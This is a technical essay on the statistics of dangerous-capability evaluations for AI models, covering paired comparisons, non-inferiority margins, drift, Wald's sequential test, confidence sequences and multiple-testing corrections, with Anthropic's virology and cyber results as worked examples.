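Anthropic states no margin in either of its risk assessments. It reports Sonnet 5's scores without intervals. For Opus 5, it reports intervals on an index that combines dozens of benchmarks, on which Opus 5 scored 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4). Anthropic calls the two "statistically indistinguishable", meaning that the difference is not significant. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the upper 95% bound on Opus 5's lead is about 6 points. That is more than four months of progress at the baseline rate of 16.4 points a year that Anterola and colleagues used.

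Even this bound may be too low. Anthropic computed the intervals by refitting the index on random samples of 80% of the benchmarks. If it drew each sample without replacement, the samples overlapped heavily. For a simple average, this method would give intervals only half as wide as ordinary ones. Doubling the widths to correct for this would raise the bound to about 11 points.

In biology, Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the Virology Capabilities Test, 59% against 56%. Anthropic still judged Opus 5 the weaker model, largely because of three runs in which a model had 24 hours to plan the design of 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its single run. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. These runs are closer to real research than a question set is, and the repeated cause of failure makes them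 more informative than the counts alone. But chance could also explain the result. If the two models were equally likely to finish and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, the successful run would be Mythos 5's a third of the time.

The claim that Opus 5 is worse at writing software exploits has much better support. It produced a working exploit for the Firefox browser in 131 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. The trials share 50 starting points, but even if they were only as informative as 50 independent trials, Opus 5 would still be about 22 points behind at the upper bound. With a gap that large, the choice of margin hardly matters. The conclusion depends on the task, however, because the UK AI Security Institute found the two models similarly capable in simulated attacks on networks.

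### Scoring both models on the same items

When scores are close, the most efficient test gives both models the same items and compares their answers one by one. Here is an invented result for 300 questions:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 150 | 18 |
| Old model wrong | 24 | 108 |

The old model got 168 of the 300 questions right (56%) and the new one got 174 (58%). The models were both right or both wrong on 258 questions, which cancel out of the comparison. Of the other 42 (14%), the new model got 24 right and the old model got 18.

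To find the confidence bound, the tester gives each question a value of +1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the old model is right, and 0 otherwise. Their average is the difference in scores, 2 points. Their variance is the share of questions that only one model gets right, 0.14, minus the square of the difference. The standard error is therefore √((0.14 − 0.02²) ÷ 300), or about 2.16 points, and the upper 95% bound is 2 + 1.645 × 2.16, or about 5.5 points. The new model would pass with a margin of 6 points but not with a margin of 5.

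The usual significance test for such a table is McNemar's test, which measures only how surprising a split of 24 against 18 is. It gives a p-value of about 44%, so a developer could truthfully report no significant difference. A tester who treated the scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would get a bound of 8.6 points.

If the models are equally good, the variance is just the share of disagreement, which gives the number of items needed:

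*n* = (*z*<sub>1−α</sub> + *z*<sub>1−β</sub>)² × disagreement ÷ margin²

The leading factor is again about 6.2. With 14% disagreement and a margin of 2 points, *n* is 6.18 × 0.14 ÷ 0.02², or about 2,160 items. By the same formula, 300 items support a margin of only about 5.4 points. If the new model is really 1 point worse, only 1 point of the 2-point margin remains, and the test needs about 8,660 items.

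Opus 5 led by 3 points on the virology test, but Anthropic's account of the test doesn't include how often the models disagreed, so a reader can't calculate the upper bound on that lead. For example, if the test had 300 questions and the models disagreed on 14% of them, the bound would be about 6.5 points.

### An audit of compressed models

The 14% comes from research on a less dangerous subject, the compression of language models. Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, usually by storing their internal numbers less precisely, and often say the compressed version is as good as the original. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined whether the published evidence could support such claims.

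Singh first gathered 1,707 comparisons from public records of individual answers. Each compared a compressed model with its original on one task. The median change in score was 2.2 points, but the median share of items that switched between right and wrong was 12%. Most of the switches cancelled out in the score. The two models had identical scores in 145 comparisons, but they got different items right in 128 of those.

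The amount of switching determines how many items a test needs:

| Test | Typical disagreement | Items for a 1-point margin | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 4.8% | 2,993 | 749 | 333 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 9.2% | 5,661 | 1,416 | 629 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 14.0% | 8,656 | 2,164 | 962 |
| All 1,707 comparisons | 12.0% | 7,420 | 1,855 | 825 |

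GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many items, because compression changes fewer of the answers. Without pairing, MMLU would need 7,727 items for a 2-point margin.

These sample sizes give 80% power only for a one-sided test, although Singh presents them as giving it for a two-sided equivalence test. For two-sided equivalence the power is about 60%, and reaching 80% on MMLU with a 2-point margin would take about 3,000 items. A safety claim needs only the one-sided test, so the table is right for that purpose.

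Singh then audited 17 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, using selection rules fixed in advance, and dropped one because the quoted sentence did not appear in its source. None of the remaining 16 had a margin stated beforehand. None came with item-by-item results for the tasks it was about, so no outsider could rerun the comparison. Ten included no number, only words such as "negligible".

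Eleven claims included enough detail for Singh to check whether their tests were large enough for a 2-point margin, and ten passed. The eleventh passes or fails depending on the assumed disagreement rate. Stating a margin and releasing the answers would have taken these developers very little effort and let readers check the claims. Singh says the same standard should apply to any comparison of similar models, including "version against version".

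### What carries over to dangerous capabilities

The same formula applies to a new generation of model, but the 14% disagreement rate probably doesn't. A compressed model is a near copy of its original, while a new generation may succeed and fail on quite different items from its predecessor. Opus 4.8 scored 47% on the virology test and Opus 5 scored 59%, so they must disagree on at least 12% of the questions. If their answers were unrelated, they would disagree on about half. At 30% disagreement, testing with a 2-point margin takes about 4,640 items.

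Tests of dangerous capabilities are rarely that large. Anthropic describes Opus 5's result on the DNA-screening test, 7 pathogens out of 10, as similar to Opus 4.8's. With ten items and 14% disagreement, the formula gives a margin of about 29 points. This figure is rough because the normal approximation is poor for so few items.

Singh compressed four models with two methods, repeating each with five random draws of the text used to tune the compression. In 5 of the 8 combinations of model and test, which method did better depended on the draw. A comparison between single versions of two models can therefore reflect luck in how each version was made. Anthropic takes the highest score from several training snapshots in its biology tests. Doing this for the new model is cautious, but doing it for the old model makes the comparison more lenient, because a higher reference score is easier to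 stay under.

Singh also found that changing the rule for extracting answers raised one model's score on school mathematics from 23.2% to 56.6%, without changing its output. A score copied from an earlier report may therefore be useless for comparison, so the developer has to rerun the old model with the current tools and scoring.

A paired test of average scores can also miss new abilities that matter to an attacker. In the invented table, the new model scores only 2 points higher, but it solves 24 questions that the old one failed. An attacker with access to both models could solve 192 of the 300 questions, or 64%, compared with 56% before. Some of those 24 are luck, since even the same model gets different questions right when tested twice. Running each model several times would show how many are really new, and testers should look at what those questions have in common.

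Comparisons between models can also be limited by a score ceiling, as some of the uplift trials were. Anthropic stopped using one cybersecurity benchmark because the best models score at or near the maximum. An outside auditor can check the arithmetic without seeing the dangerous questions, using only the two columns of right and wrong marks.

### Drift

Suppose a developer clears each model by showing that it scores less than 5 points higher than the one before. After five such comparisons, the newest model could score nearly 25 points above the first, even if every comparison was sound. Drug researchers call the same problem biocreep. Each drug in a series is slightly worse than the one before it but still passes the comparison.

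Larger tests do not prevent drift. If each new model's true failure rate is 3 points higher than its predecessor's, and the two models disagree on 14% of items, each new model has a 98% chance of passing a 5,000-item test. Five successive models have a 92% chance of all passing, which would leave the fifth with a failure rate 15 points above the original model's. Every pass would be correct, because each increase is smaller than the margin.

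The remedy is to compare every model with the same fixed reference, preferably one tested directly against the safety threshold. In this example, the first new model would pass at 3 points above the reference, but the second, at 6 points above, would almost certainly fail. The developer would then have to assess the second model in full, and if it proved acceptable, it could become the next reference.

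The margin also can't exceed the gap between the limit and the upper bound on the reference model's success rate. If testers have shown only that this rate is below 40%, and the limit is 50%, the margin can be at most 10 points. The bound on the reference's rate and the bound on the difference between the models can each be wrong 5% of the time, so the conclusion that the new model is below the limit can be wrong up to 10% of the time unless the testers make both bounds stricter.

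To keep a fixed reference, the developer must preserve the old model and rerun it whenever the questions or tools change. Better tools may show that the old model is more dangerous than anyone thought when they cleared it. In that case, its earlier clearance no longer supports clearing the new model.

Anthropic's policy requires a published risk analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed, so the point of comparison rises with each analysis. This is reasonable if each analysis tests the new model directly. But if an analysis relies on the conclusion for an earlier model, as Sonnet 5's did with Opus 4.8, small increases in capability can add up. Sonnet 5 scored slightly lower than Opus 4.8 on the virology test, so that step shows no sign of an increase. On the capability index, however, with intervals as wide as those for Opus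 5 and Mythos 5, a successor could score about 6 points higher and still be "statistically indistinguishable". Five such steps would add 30 points, nearly twice the gap between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview.

### Whether rivals' models should count as the baseline

Drift can also happen across companies if the baseline rises with rivals' releases, as in the Amazon cyber threshold that Jackson and colleagues quote. The risk a model adds to such a baseline is called marginal risk. Suppose that 2% of would-be attackers succeed with the tools of 2023, 8% with the best models now on the market, and 9% with a new model. If the limit is 2×, the new model passes when compared with today's best models (1.1× uplift) but fails when compared with the tools of 2023 (4.5×).

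The argument for using today's baseline is that a developer should answer for the difference its own release makes. If it withheld the model, attackers would still succeed 8% of the time, and honest users would go without whatever the model offers. If only one company holds back, it may also lose customers to a less careful competitor.

The argument against it is that many small additions can produce a large total for which no company is responsible. The rise from 2% to 8% might have come from six releases that each added one percentage point. That could happen without anyone having judged 8% acceptable, even though risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, is supposed to bring harm down to an acceptable level. The baseline may also be temporary. If the rivals later added effective safeguards, attackers would fall back to 2%, unless the new model was still available to help them.

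The strength of that last point depends on the rival. A company that runs its model on its own servers can restrict it later, so a second model with the same abilities makes the problem harder to fix. If people have already downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall it, and a developer has a much better case for treating that model's abilities as part of the baseline. Even then, the 4.5× figure is the better guide to whether the new model belongs in the dangerous category, while the 1.1× figure is relevant to whether withholding the new model would do any good.

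## Indifference zones and tests that stop early

A test with a single limit hardly distinguishes models just above the limit from models just below it. In the 20-task example, with a limit of 50% and a pass mark of 5, a model with a true success rate of 51% passes 1.7% of the time, and a model with a rate of 49%, which should pass, does so only 2.6% of the time.

Using more tasks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For any fixed number of tasks, the chance of passing changes smoothly with the true rate, so it can't jump from under 5% to over 95% at the limit. Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, describe this as a conflict between the two error rates. At the limit, the chance of clearing a model that is barely too dangerous and the chance of failing to clear one that is barely safe add up to 100%, so no such test can keep both at 5%.

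The solution is to set two limits with a gap between them. The testers promise a low error rate for models at or below the lower limit and for models at or above the upper one, but not for models in the gap, which statisticians call an indifference zone. With error rates of 5%, limits of 49% and 51% require about 6,800 trials, while limits of 40% and 60% require about 65.

### Out below 50%, in above 80%

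In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on two long virology tasks, which covered designing the work and writing the laboratory protocols needed to acquire a dangerous virus. A score below 50% meant that a model did not need stronger safeguards, a score above 80% meant that it did, and a score in between meant that it needed more evaluation.

If we treat these two figures as true success rates, we can design a test with known error rates. At least 95% of the time, a model at 50% or less should get the verdict "below", and a model at 80% or more should get "above". The normal approximation gives a fixed test of about 25 trials. If the verdict is "above" for 17 or more successes in 25 trials, a model at 50% wrongly gets "above" in 5.4% of tests, and a model at 80% wrongly gets "below" in 4.7%. Keeping both error rates under 5% takes 28 trials, with at least 19 successes required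 for "above".

Anthropic scored one of the tasks by whether at least one of five attempts succeeded. Each trial is then a batch of five attempts, so 28 trials would take 140 attempts.

### Wald's sequential test

The result is often clear long before the last trial. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) set out a test that applies a stopping rule after every trial. It was first used in wartime quality control.

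The tester compares how probable the results so far would be at each of the two limits. A success is 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6, times as probable for a model at 80% as for one at 50%. A failure is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4, times as probable. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the tester keeps a running total:

- start at zero
- add 0.47 for each success and subtract 0.92 for each failure
- stop with the verdict "above" if the total reaches +2.94
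- stop with the verdict "below" if it reaches −2.94

The boundaries come from the error rates:

upper boundary = ln[(1 − false clearance rate) ÷ false alarm rate]

lower boundary = ln[false clearance rate ÷ (1 − false alarm rate)]

With both error rates set at 5%, the upper boundary is ln 19, or 2.94. Seven successes in a row are enough for a verdict of "above", and four failures in a row are enough for "below". Mixed results take longer because each failure cancels about two successes. If a false clearance is the worse error, the tester can set its rate at 1% and allow 10% for false alarms. The boundaries are then −4.50 and +2.29, and either verdict takes at least five trials.

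Wald's formulas give an average of about 12 trials if the true rate is 50%, 14 if it is 80%, and 20 if it is near 66%, where gains and losses cancel out on average. These figures are low because the formulas ignore how far the total overshoots the boundary, which it usually does. Counting the possible sequences of results gives averages of 14, 16 and 25 trials, compared with 28 for the fixed test.

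The overshoot also makes errors rarer than planned. In this design, 3.7% of models at 50% get the verdict "above", and 3.6% of models at 80% get "below". The formal guarantee is slightly weaker than the 5% target, since it caps each rate at 5.3%. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) explains that with Wald's boundaries, one error rate can slightly exceed its target, but the sum of the two can't exceed the sum of the targets. In an example the paper takes from Younes, with targets of 20% and 10%, the formal caps were 22.2% and 12.5%, but the rates in 10,000 simulated tests were 17.5% and 8.2%.

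Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that when the true rate is at either limit, no test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average than Wald's. The proof doesn't cover true rates between the limits, where a fixed-length test can need fewer trials. With error rates of 0.1% on each side, Wald's formulas give an average of 111 trials for a model with a true rate near 66%, while a fixed-length test needs about 86.

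### What the zone leaves open

An operating characteristic curve shows how a test treats every possible model. The horizontal axis is the true success rate, and the vertical axis is the probability of one of the verdicts, here "below". For a perfect test with one limit, the curve would be flat at 100% up to the limit and then drop straight to zero. For a real test it is a slope. The curve for the virology design starts near 100%, is still at 96% when the true rate is 50%, falls steeply through the zone, and levels out near zero after 80%:

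| True success rate | Verdict "below" | Verdict "above" | Average trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | over 99% | under 1% | 9 |
| 50% | 96% | 4% | 14 |
| 60% | 77% | 23% | 22 |
| 66% | 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 80% | 4% | 96% | 16 |
| 90% | under 1% | over 99% | 10 |

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses with Confidence Limits* (Chen, 2010) defines the indifference zone as the range where the testers place no requirement on this curve. A model at 66% still gets a verdict, but the verdict could go either way. Neither verdict counts as an error, because the testers said beforehand that both were acceptable.

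If the policy's real limit is 50%, this test has a 77% chance of clearing a model at 60%. In a safety test, the upper edge of the indifference zone should therefore be the limit itself, as in EPA's gray region when danger is presumed. Legay and Delahaye describe a different convention from computer science, in which the zone extends equally far on both sides of the limit. A safety tester who used that convention would clear many models that are slightly over the limit.

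Anthropic's middle range is a range of scores, whereas Wald's indifference zone is a range of true rates. A score of 65% is inconclusive and leads to further evaluation, but Wald's test nearly always reaches a verdict eventually on a model with a true rate of 65%. Under Anthropic's rule, extra trials make an inconclusive result more likely for such a model, even though they would make a confidence interval narrower. The model scores between 50% and 80% about nine times in ten with 20 trials, and almost always with 200.

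A range of scores also doesn't determine the error rates by itself, because they depend on the number of trials. A model with a true rate of 80% scores below 50% in 5.8% of five-trial tests but in fewer than 0.1% of 20-trial tests. A model with a true rate of 50% scores below 50% in only 41% of 20-trial tests, so the rule often fails to clear a model whose true rate is at the lower limit of the range.

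Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one virology task and 0.72 on the other, and Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635, so three of the four scores were in the middle range. The 0.83 counts more strongly against Opus 4 if it comes from more trials. Both 5 successes in 6 trials and 25 in 30 round to 0.83, but a model with a true success rate of 50% would do at least that well in 11% of tests with 6 trials and in only about 1 in 6,000 tests with 30 trials.

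### Ranking and model checking

In 1954 Bechhofer applied the same idea to choosing the best of several options, such as crop varieties. The researcher chooses a difference worth detecting and the desired probability of a correct ranking when the difference is at least that large. Those two choices determine the sample size. Researchers comparing crop varieties had usually tested whether all the yields were equal, which didn't identify the variety a farmer should plant.

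A developer might face this problem if it has five snapshots of a model from different points in training but can afford an uplift trial on only one. Suppose it wants a 95% chance of picking the most capable snapshot whenever that snapshot's success rate is at least 10 percentage points above the others. With success rates near 50%, this takes about 235 attempts per snapshot, or about 136 if there are only two snapshots.

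Bechhofer's guarantee doesn't apply if the lead is smaller than 10 points. Hong, Fan and Luo note that researchers have found procedures that satisfy it but don't guarantee at least a 95% chance of picking a snapshot within 10 points of the best. A developer who wants this second guarantee, which is probably the more useful of the two, needs a procedure designed to provide it.

Computer scientists use indifference zones in statistical model checking, where they simulate a system many times to decide whether it meets a requirement with at least a stated probability. Engineers have checked electronic circuits this way. As in AI evaluation, the tester has to be able to run the system but doesn't need to understand how it works inside. According to Legay and Delahaye, the method works only for systems whose true probability of meeting the requirement is some distance from the stated probability.

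An indifference zone has no role when testers have a fixed set of records and can't run the system again, because its purpose is to determine how many trials to run. An outside reviewer with only a developer's published results is in this position. The reviewer can compute a confidence bound and say which limits the data rule out, but can't choose a zone and expect the data to meet both error rates.

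### Choosing the width

The table gives approximate numbers of trials for zones with an upper edge of 80%, using 5% error rates and Wald's formulas for the averages:

| Zone | Fixed test | Wald's test, true rate at lower edge | At upper edge | At the hardest rate inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 25 | 12 | 14 | 20 |
| 60% to 80% | 54 | 25 | 29 | 43 |
| 70% to 80% | 200 | 94 | 103 | 160 |
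| 75% to 80% | 750 | 360 | 380 | 600 |

As with EPA's gray region, halving the width of the indifference zone roughly quadruples the number of samples needed, whether or not the test can stop early. Stopping early halves that number when the model's true value is at an edge of the zone, but narrowing the zone from 20 points to 10 adds far more samples than stopping early saves.

The width of the indifference zone should depend on the consequences of each verdict. If the upper edge is the safety limit, the lower edge is the rate at which the developer would start to object to unnecessary safeguards. With a limit of 80%, a developer who would accept the safeguards for a model at 65% but not for one at 55% could set the lower edge at 60% and run about 54 trials. If the budget covers only 25 trials, the zone runs from 50% to 80%, and the developer should report that range so that readers know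 a model at 70% had little chance of a reliable verdict. Running 750 trials to separate 75% from 80% makes little sense if the limit itself is uncertain by 10 points.

### How much early stopping saves

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that when the dangerous capability is absent, Wald's test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed test with the same guarantees. Suppose the limit is 10%, the lower edge of the zone is 1%, and both error rates are 5%. The smallest fixed test has 61 trials and allows at most two successes. Wald's test can stop and clear a model after 31 failures in a row. For a model with a true rate of 1%, it takes about 39 trials on average, or 36% fewer than the fixed test.

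With a 10% limit and a 5% false clearance rate, clearing a model takes at least 29 trials, whatever the stopping rule. If a developer already planned to run 29 trials and allow no successes, stopping early can shorten the test only for models that succeed in a trial.

Stopping early can save a lot of money when testing AI agents, which work through many steps on each task. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) estimates that checking 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at frontier-model prices. He used Wald's test to detect whether a change had made an agent worse, with "inconclusive" as a third verdict, and reports 78% fewer trials across three scenarios. Savings of that size are plausible when the true rate is well outside the indifference zone. In the virology design, the test would usually end after four or five trials for a model with a true rate of 10%.

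Some other reported savings come from stopping once an estimate is precise enough, rather than once it is clear which side of a threshold the model is on. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) cut the cost of a set of image-and-language benchmarks by 80% by stopping when the confidence interval reached ±2.5 points. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when an interval is narrow enough or has nearly stopped shrinking. In nine settings, the tool removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials and changed the scores by at most 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1.

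A precise estimate doesn't always settle which side of a limit a model is on. An interval from 48% to 52% is narrow but still contains a 50% limit. For a model near 10%, a test against that limit could stop long before the estimate is precise. Stopping on precision is also risky when successes are rare, because a run of failures shrinks the interval quickly and could end the test just before the first success. Pilditch's tool therefore multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated rate is under 1%. The lowest rate in the nine settings was about 5%, so those results don't test this safeguard, which he checked separately.

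### Capping the number of trials

Wald's test always ends eventually, but testers can't know in advance how many trials it will take, so those with a deadline need to set a maximum. In the virology design, a model near 66% has a 30% chance of still being tested after 28 trials, the length of the fixed test.

If the testers stop at 40 trials and call any unfinished test inconclusive, the result is inconclusive for about 2% of models at either edge of the zone and 15% of models near 66%. The cap can't increase either error rate, because it only removes verdicts. If the testers instead forced a verdict at trial 40, the false clearance rate at 80% could rise from 3.6% to as much as 6.1%.

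Chen builds the maximum into the test by using confidence limits. In the virology example, the tester would compute a lower and an upper bound after each trial, stopping with "above" once the lower bound reached 50% and with "below" once the upper bound fell to 80%. An interval narrower than the zone can't extend past both edges, so the test must end by the time the interval is that narrow. If both conditions hold at once, the tester follows a rule chosen beforehand. Checking repeatedly raises the error rates, so Chen makes the confidence limits stricter until the rates at both edges meet their targets. The calculation takes more work than Wald's running total, but a tester with a fixed budget would probably accept that in exchange for a guaranteed end.

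### Testing until the wanted answer appears

Early stopping is sound only with a test designed for it. Suppose a developer uses the ordinary exact test, with a limit of 50% and a significance level of 5%, but checks the result after every task and stops as soon as the model passes. A model at exactly 50% then has a 10% chance of passing within 20 tasks and a 13% chance within 30. With unlimited tasks, it is certain to pass. The developer could report the final result truthfully, and a reader who saw only that calculation would find nothing wrong with it.

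One remedy is to plan a fixed number of checks and use a stricter cutoff at each. Arviv and colleagues use Pocock's 1977 method, which applies the same cutoff at every check. With five checks and an overall two-sided error rate of 5%, each check uses a significance level of about 1.6%. Their version relies on the normal approximation, so it is unsuitable for models that almost never succeed.

A confidence sequence allows unlimited checks. It is a series of intervals, one after each trial, built so that all of them together contain the true rate with a stated probability, such as 95%. An ordinary 95% interval makes that promise for only one sample size, fixed in advance. With a confidence sequence, testers can look whenever they like and stop for any reason. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple way to build one by dividing the allowed error δ among all future trials. The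 interval after trial *n* gets a share of 6δ ÷ (π²*n*²), and these shares add up to δ however long the test runs. The interval then extends

*b*<sub>*n*</sub> = √(ln(2/δ<sub>*n*</sub>) ÷ 2*n*)

on each side of the observed rate, where δ<sub>*n*</sub> is that trial's share.

This construction is far too wide when successes are rare. If a model never succeeds, it takes about 890 trials to show that the rate is below 10%, compared with 29 for the exact test. A better method takes the average probability of the results over all rates from 0 to 10%, weighted equally, and divides it by their probability at 10%. The tester can clear the model once this ratio reaches 20. If the true rate is 10% or more, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. The ratio is an e-value, the measure of evidence that Koobs and Koning use for margins. A model that never succeeds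 passes after 43 trials, so being able to stop at any time requires 14 more trials than the exact test.

A confidence sequence needs no indifference zone. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the natural stopping rule of testing until the whole interval is on one side of the limit. But a model very close to the limit could take thousands of trials, and a model exactly at it would probably never get a verdict. Testers with a finite budget therefore still can't resolve some true rates near the limit, even though they didn't set an indifference zone.

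The same approach can put an upper bound on the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure that testers haven't seen before. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) compute such a bound in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. The developer can check it after every session and stop when it falls below a chosen level. On records of coding agents at work, their bound was tighter than a standard one that is valid at only one sample size. However, it doesn't account for how severe a new failure would be, so a developer worried about one rare catastrophe would have to set the level extremely low.

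### A test for effects that are large enough to matter

A sequential test of "no effect" can also be too sensitive, because with enough data it will detect uplift too small to matter. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (Shim, 2025) proposes a "truncated mixture" test whose null hypothesis is that the effect lies inside a zone around zero. The test averages the probability of the data over all effect sizes, then over only those inside the zone, giving small effects more weight in both averages. The tester stops and declares a meaningful effect when the first average reaches 1/α times the second, where α is the error rate. For an error rate of 5%, the first average must be 20 times the second.

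In Wald's test, either verdict is acceptable for a model inside the zone, but in Shim's test, declaring a meaningful effect when the true effect is inside the zone is an error, which the test is supposed to keep rare. Shim's test also can't stop early to conclude that the effect is small. If it reaches its maximum length without a verdict, the tester has only failed to show a meaningful effect, which doesn't establish that the model is below the safety threshold.

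The test isn't ready for that use either, because safety thresholds need a one-sided test and Shim has no proof for one. In his simulations, the obvious one-sided version made far too many errors, but a modified version stayed within its error limit. Even his argument for the two-sided test relies on simulation for one step and mainly on intuition for another. This two-sided version kept its error rates within their limits in simulations, but apparently didn't when he took the first average only over effects outside the zone. The simulations also used normally distributed data with a known variance, which a pass-or-fail evaluation doesn't produce.

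### Order, restarts and reported scores

The order of the tasks can change the result of a sequential test, but not of a fixed test. If the hardest four virology trials came first, a fairly capable model could fail them all and be judged below the threshold right away. If the easiest seven came first, a weaker model could be judged above it. Testers have to shuffle the tasks before they begin. They also have to keep the tools and prompts the same throughout, because the running total assumes a single success rate.

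A more serious abuse is for a developer to restart Wald's test from zero whenever it gives the verdict "above". A model at 80% has a 3.6% chance of clearance in one run, but a 31% chance of at least one clearance in ten. For a model near 66%, the chance is 75% in two runs. Each run follows the rules on its own, so the only protection is to register the test beforehand and publish every run. With a confidence sequence, the developer may keep testing after a disappointing result, provided all the earlier trials stay in the calculation.

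The score when a test stops early is also a poor estimate of the true rate. Shim notes that early stopping tends to exaggerate effects, because an unusually strong run of results ends the test. A model that fails its first four trials gets the verdict "below", but its true success rate could easily be 30%, since a model with that rate fails four trials in a row 24% of the time. The developer should report the verdict and the number of trials, and not present 0% as the model's measured ability.

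## Combining many evaluations into one verdict

Developers rarely rely on one evaluation to decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. Anthropic's biology tests for Claude Opus 4 included a planning trial, a DNA-screening test, two long virology tasks and a set of expert questions. Each test can have its own 5% error rate, but the error rate of the overall verdict depends on how the developer combines the results.

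### Passing every test

Suppose a policy sets limits on ten capabilities, and a developer may call a model "below the threshold" only if it is below all ten limits. The null hypothesis is that the model is at or above at least one limit. The developer tests each capability at the 5% level and clears the model only if it passes all ten tests.

A developer who clears a model only if it passes all ten tests, each at the 5% level, doesn't need to correct for the number of tests. If the model is over the limit on capability 7, the developer can clear it only if the seventh test is wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other nine passes can only make clearance less likely, whether or not the test results are correlated. Berger (1980) proved this in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* for products such as upholstery fabric, which has to meet separate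 standards for strength, colorfastness and flammability. Statisticians call the method an intersection-union test. The two one-sided tests for equivalence are an example.

The error rate comes closest to 5% when a product just fails one standard and easily meets the others. For example, a model trained heavily for programming could be at the cyber limit but far below the biological limits.

The drawback is lower power. If the ten tests are independent and each has a 90% chance of clearing a safe model, the model passes all ten only 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>). For an 80% chance of passing all ten, each test needs about 98% power, which takes roughly 56% more trials than 90% power. Under the earlier designs for a 10% limit, a model with a true success rate of 1% on every capability would pass all ten tests only 5% of the time with 29 tasks per test, but 79% of the time with 61.

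Drug companies have the same problem when a migraine drug must relieve both pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, the chance of showing both effects is 64%. Some have suggested compensating by testing each effect at a significance level of 6% or 7% instead of 5%. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) calls this "not acceptable". In AI testing, a looser significance level would raise the false clearance rate for a model that is dangerous in only one respect, so the developer should run more tasks instead.

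### Raising the alarm if any test fires

In a union-intersection test, testers instead presume the model is safe and raise an alarm if any of the ten tests puts it above a limit. For a model exactly at every limit, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%.

The 40% figure is a worst case for capability limits, because a model well below its limits sets off few alarms. But it is the normal case for uplift trials that test for any effect at all, because a model that provides no uplift exactly matches the null hypothesis.

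The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so ten tests at the 0.5% level produce at least one false alarm at most 5% of the time, even if the tests are correlated. But the correction also makes each test more likely to miss a real danger. A test with 80% power at the 5% level has only about 46% power at the 0.5% level.

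Whether to accept that loss depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm only triggers a second test on fresh tasks, testers can probably tolerate many false alarms and should skip the correction in the first round.

### Ruling out one step of a chain

Some harms require an attacker to complete every step of a chain, so a model that cannot get an attacker through one of the steps may not be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum describes "bottleneck assessments" based on this idea. The chance of completing the whole chain can't exceed the chance of completing its hardest step, so if the chance of completing one step is at most 10%, the chance of completing the chain is also at most 10%.

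If the developer names one step beforehand, a single test at the 5% level is enough. If it tests five steps and then cites whichever one the model failed, it has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>) of clearing a model that is at the limit on all five. With a 10% limit and no successes allowed, the developer can name one step and run 29 tasks, or run 44 tasks on each of the five steps and cite any that the model fails. A reader who sees only the failed step can't tell which of these the developer did, unless the developer registered its plan.

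Experts can also pick the wrong step as the barrier. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard for novices, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the group without AI succeeded. A developer who cleared a model because it gave no help with cell culture would have relied on a weak barrier.

Attackers can also combine models, as the Forum warns. Suppose one model gives an attacker a 5% chance of completing the first of two steps and an 80% chance of completing the second, and another model does the reverse. If the steps are independent, the attacker completes both 4% of the time with either model alone, but 64% of the time using the better model for each step.

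### When Bonferroni and Simes corrections apply

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose Bonferroni and Simes corrections for evaluating several capabilities at once. Whether a developer needs one depends on the claim:

| Claim | Rule | Bonferroni level for each of ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model is below every limit | All ten tests must clear it | 5% (no correction) |
| The model is above at least one limit | Any test can raise the alarm | 0.5% |
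| The model fails at some step of a ten-step chain | Any step can clear it | 0.5%, or 5% for one step named beforehand |
| The model is below these particular limits | Each test clears one capability | 0.5% |

The last claim matters if a developer drops its biological safeguards when the model passes the biology test and its cyber safeguards when the model passes the cyber test. Without a correction, a model exactly at the limit for all ten capabilities would get at least one false clearance 40% of the time. With a 10% limit, the correction raises the shortest clean run that clears a capability from 29 tasks to 51. A developer could reasonably treat each decision separately and allow a 5% error rate for each if the policy promises that rate per capability, but not if it promises 5% for the model as a whole.

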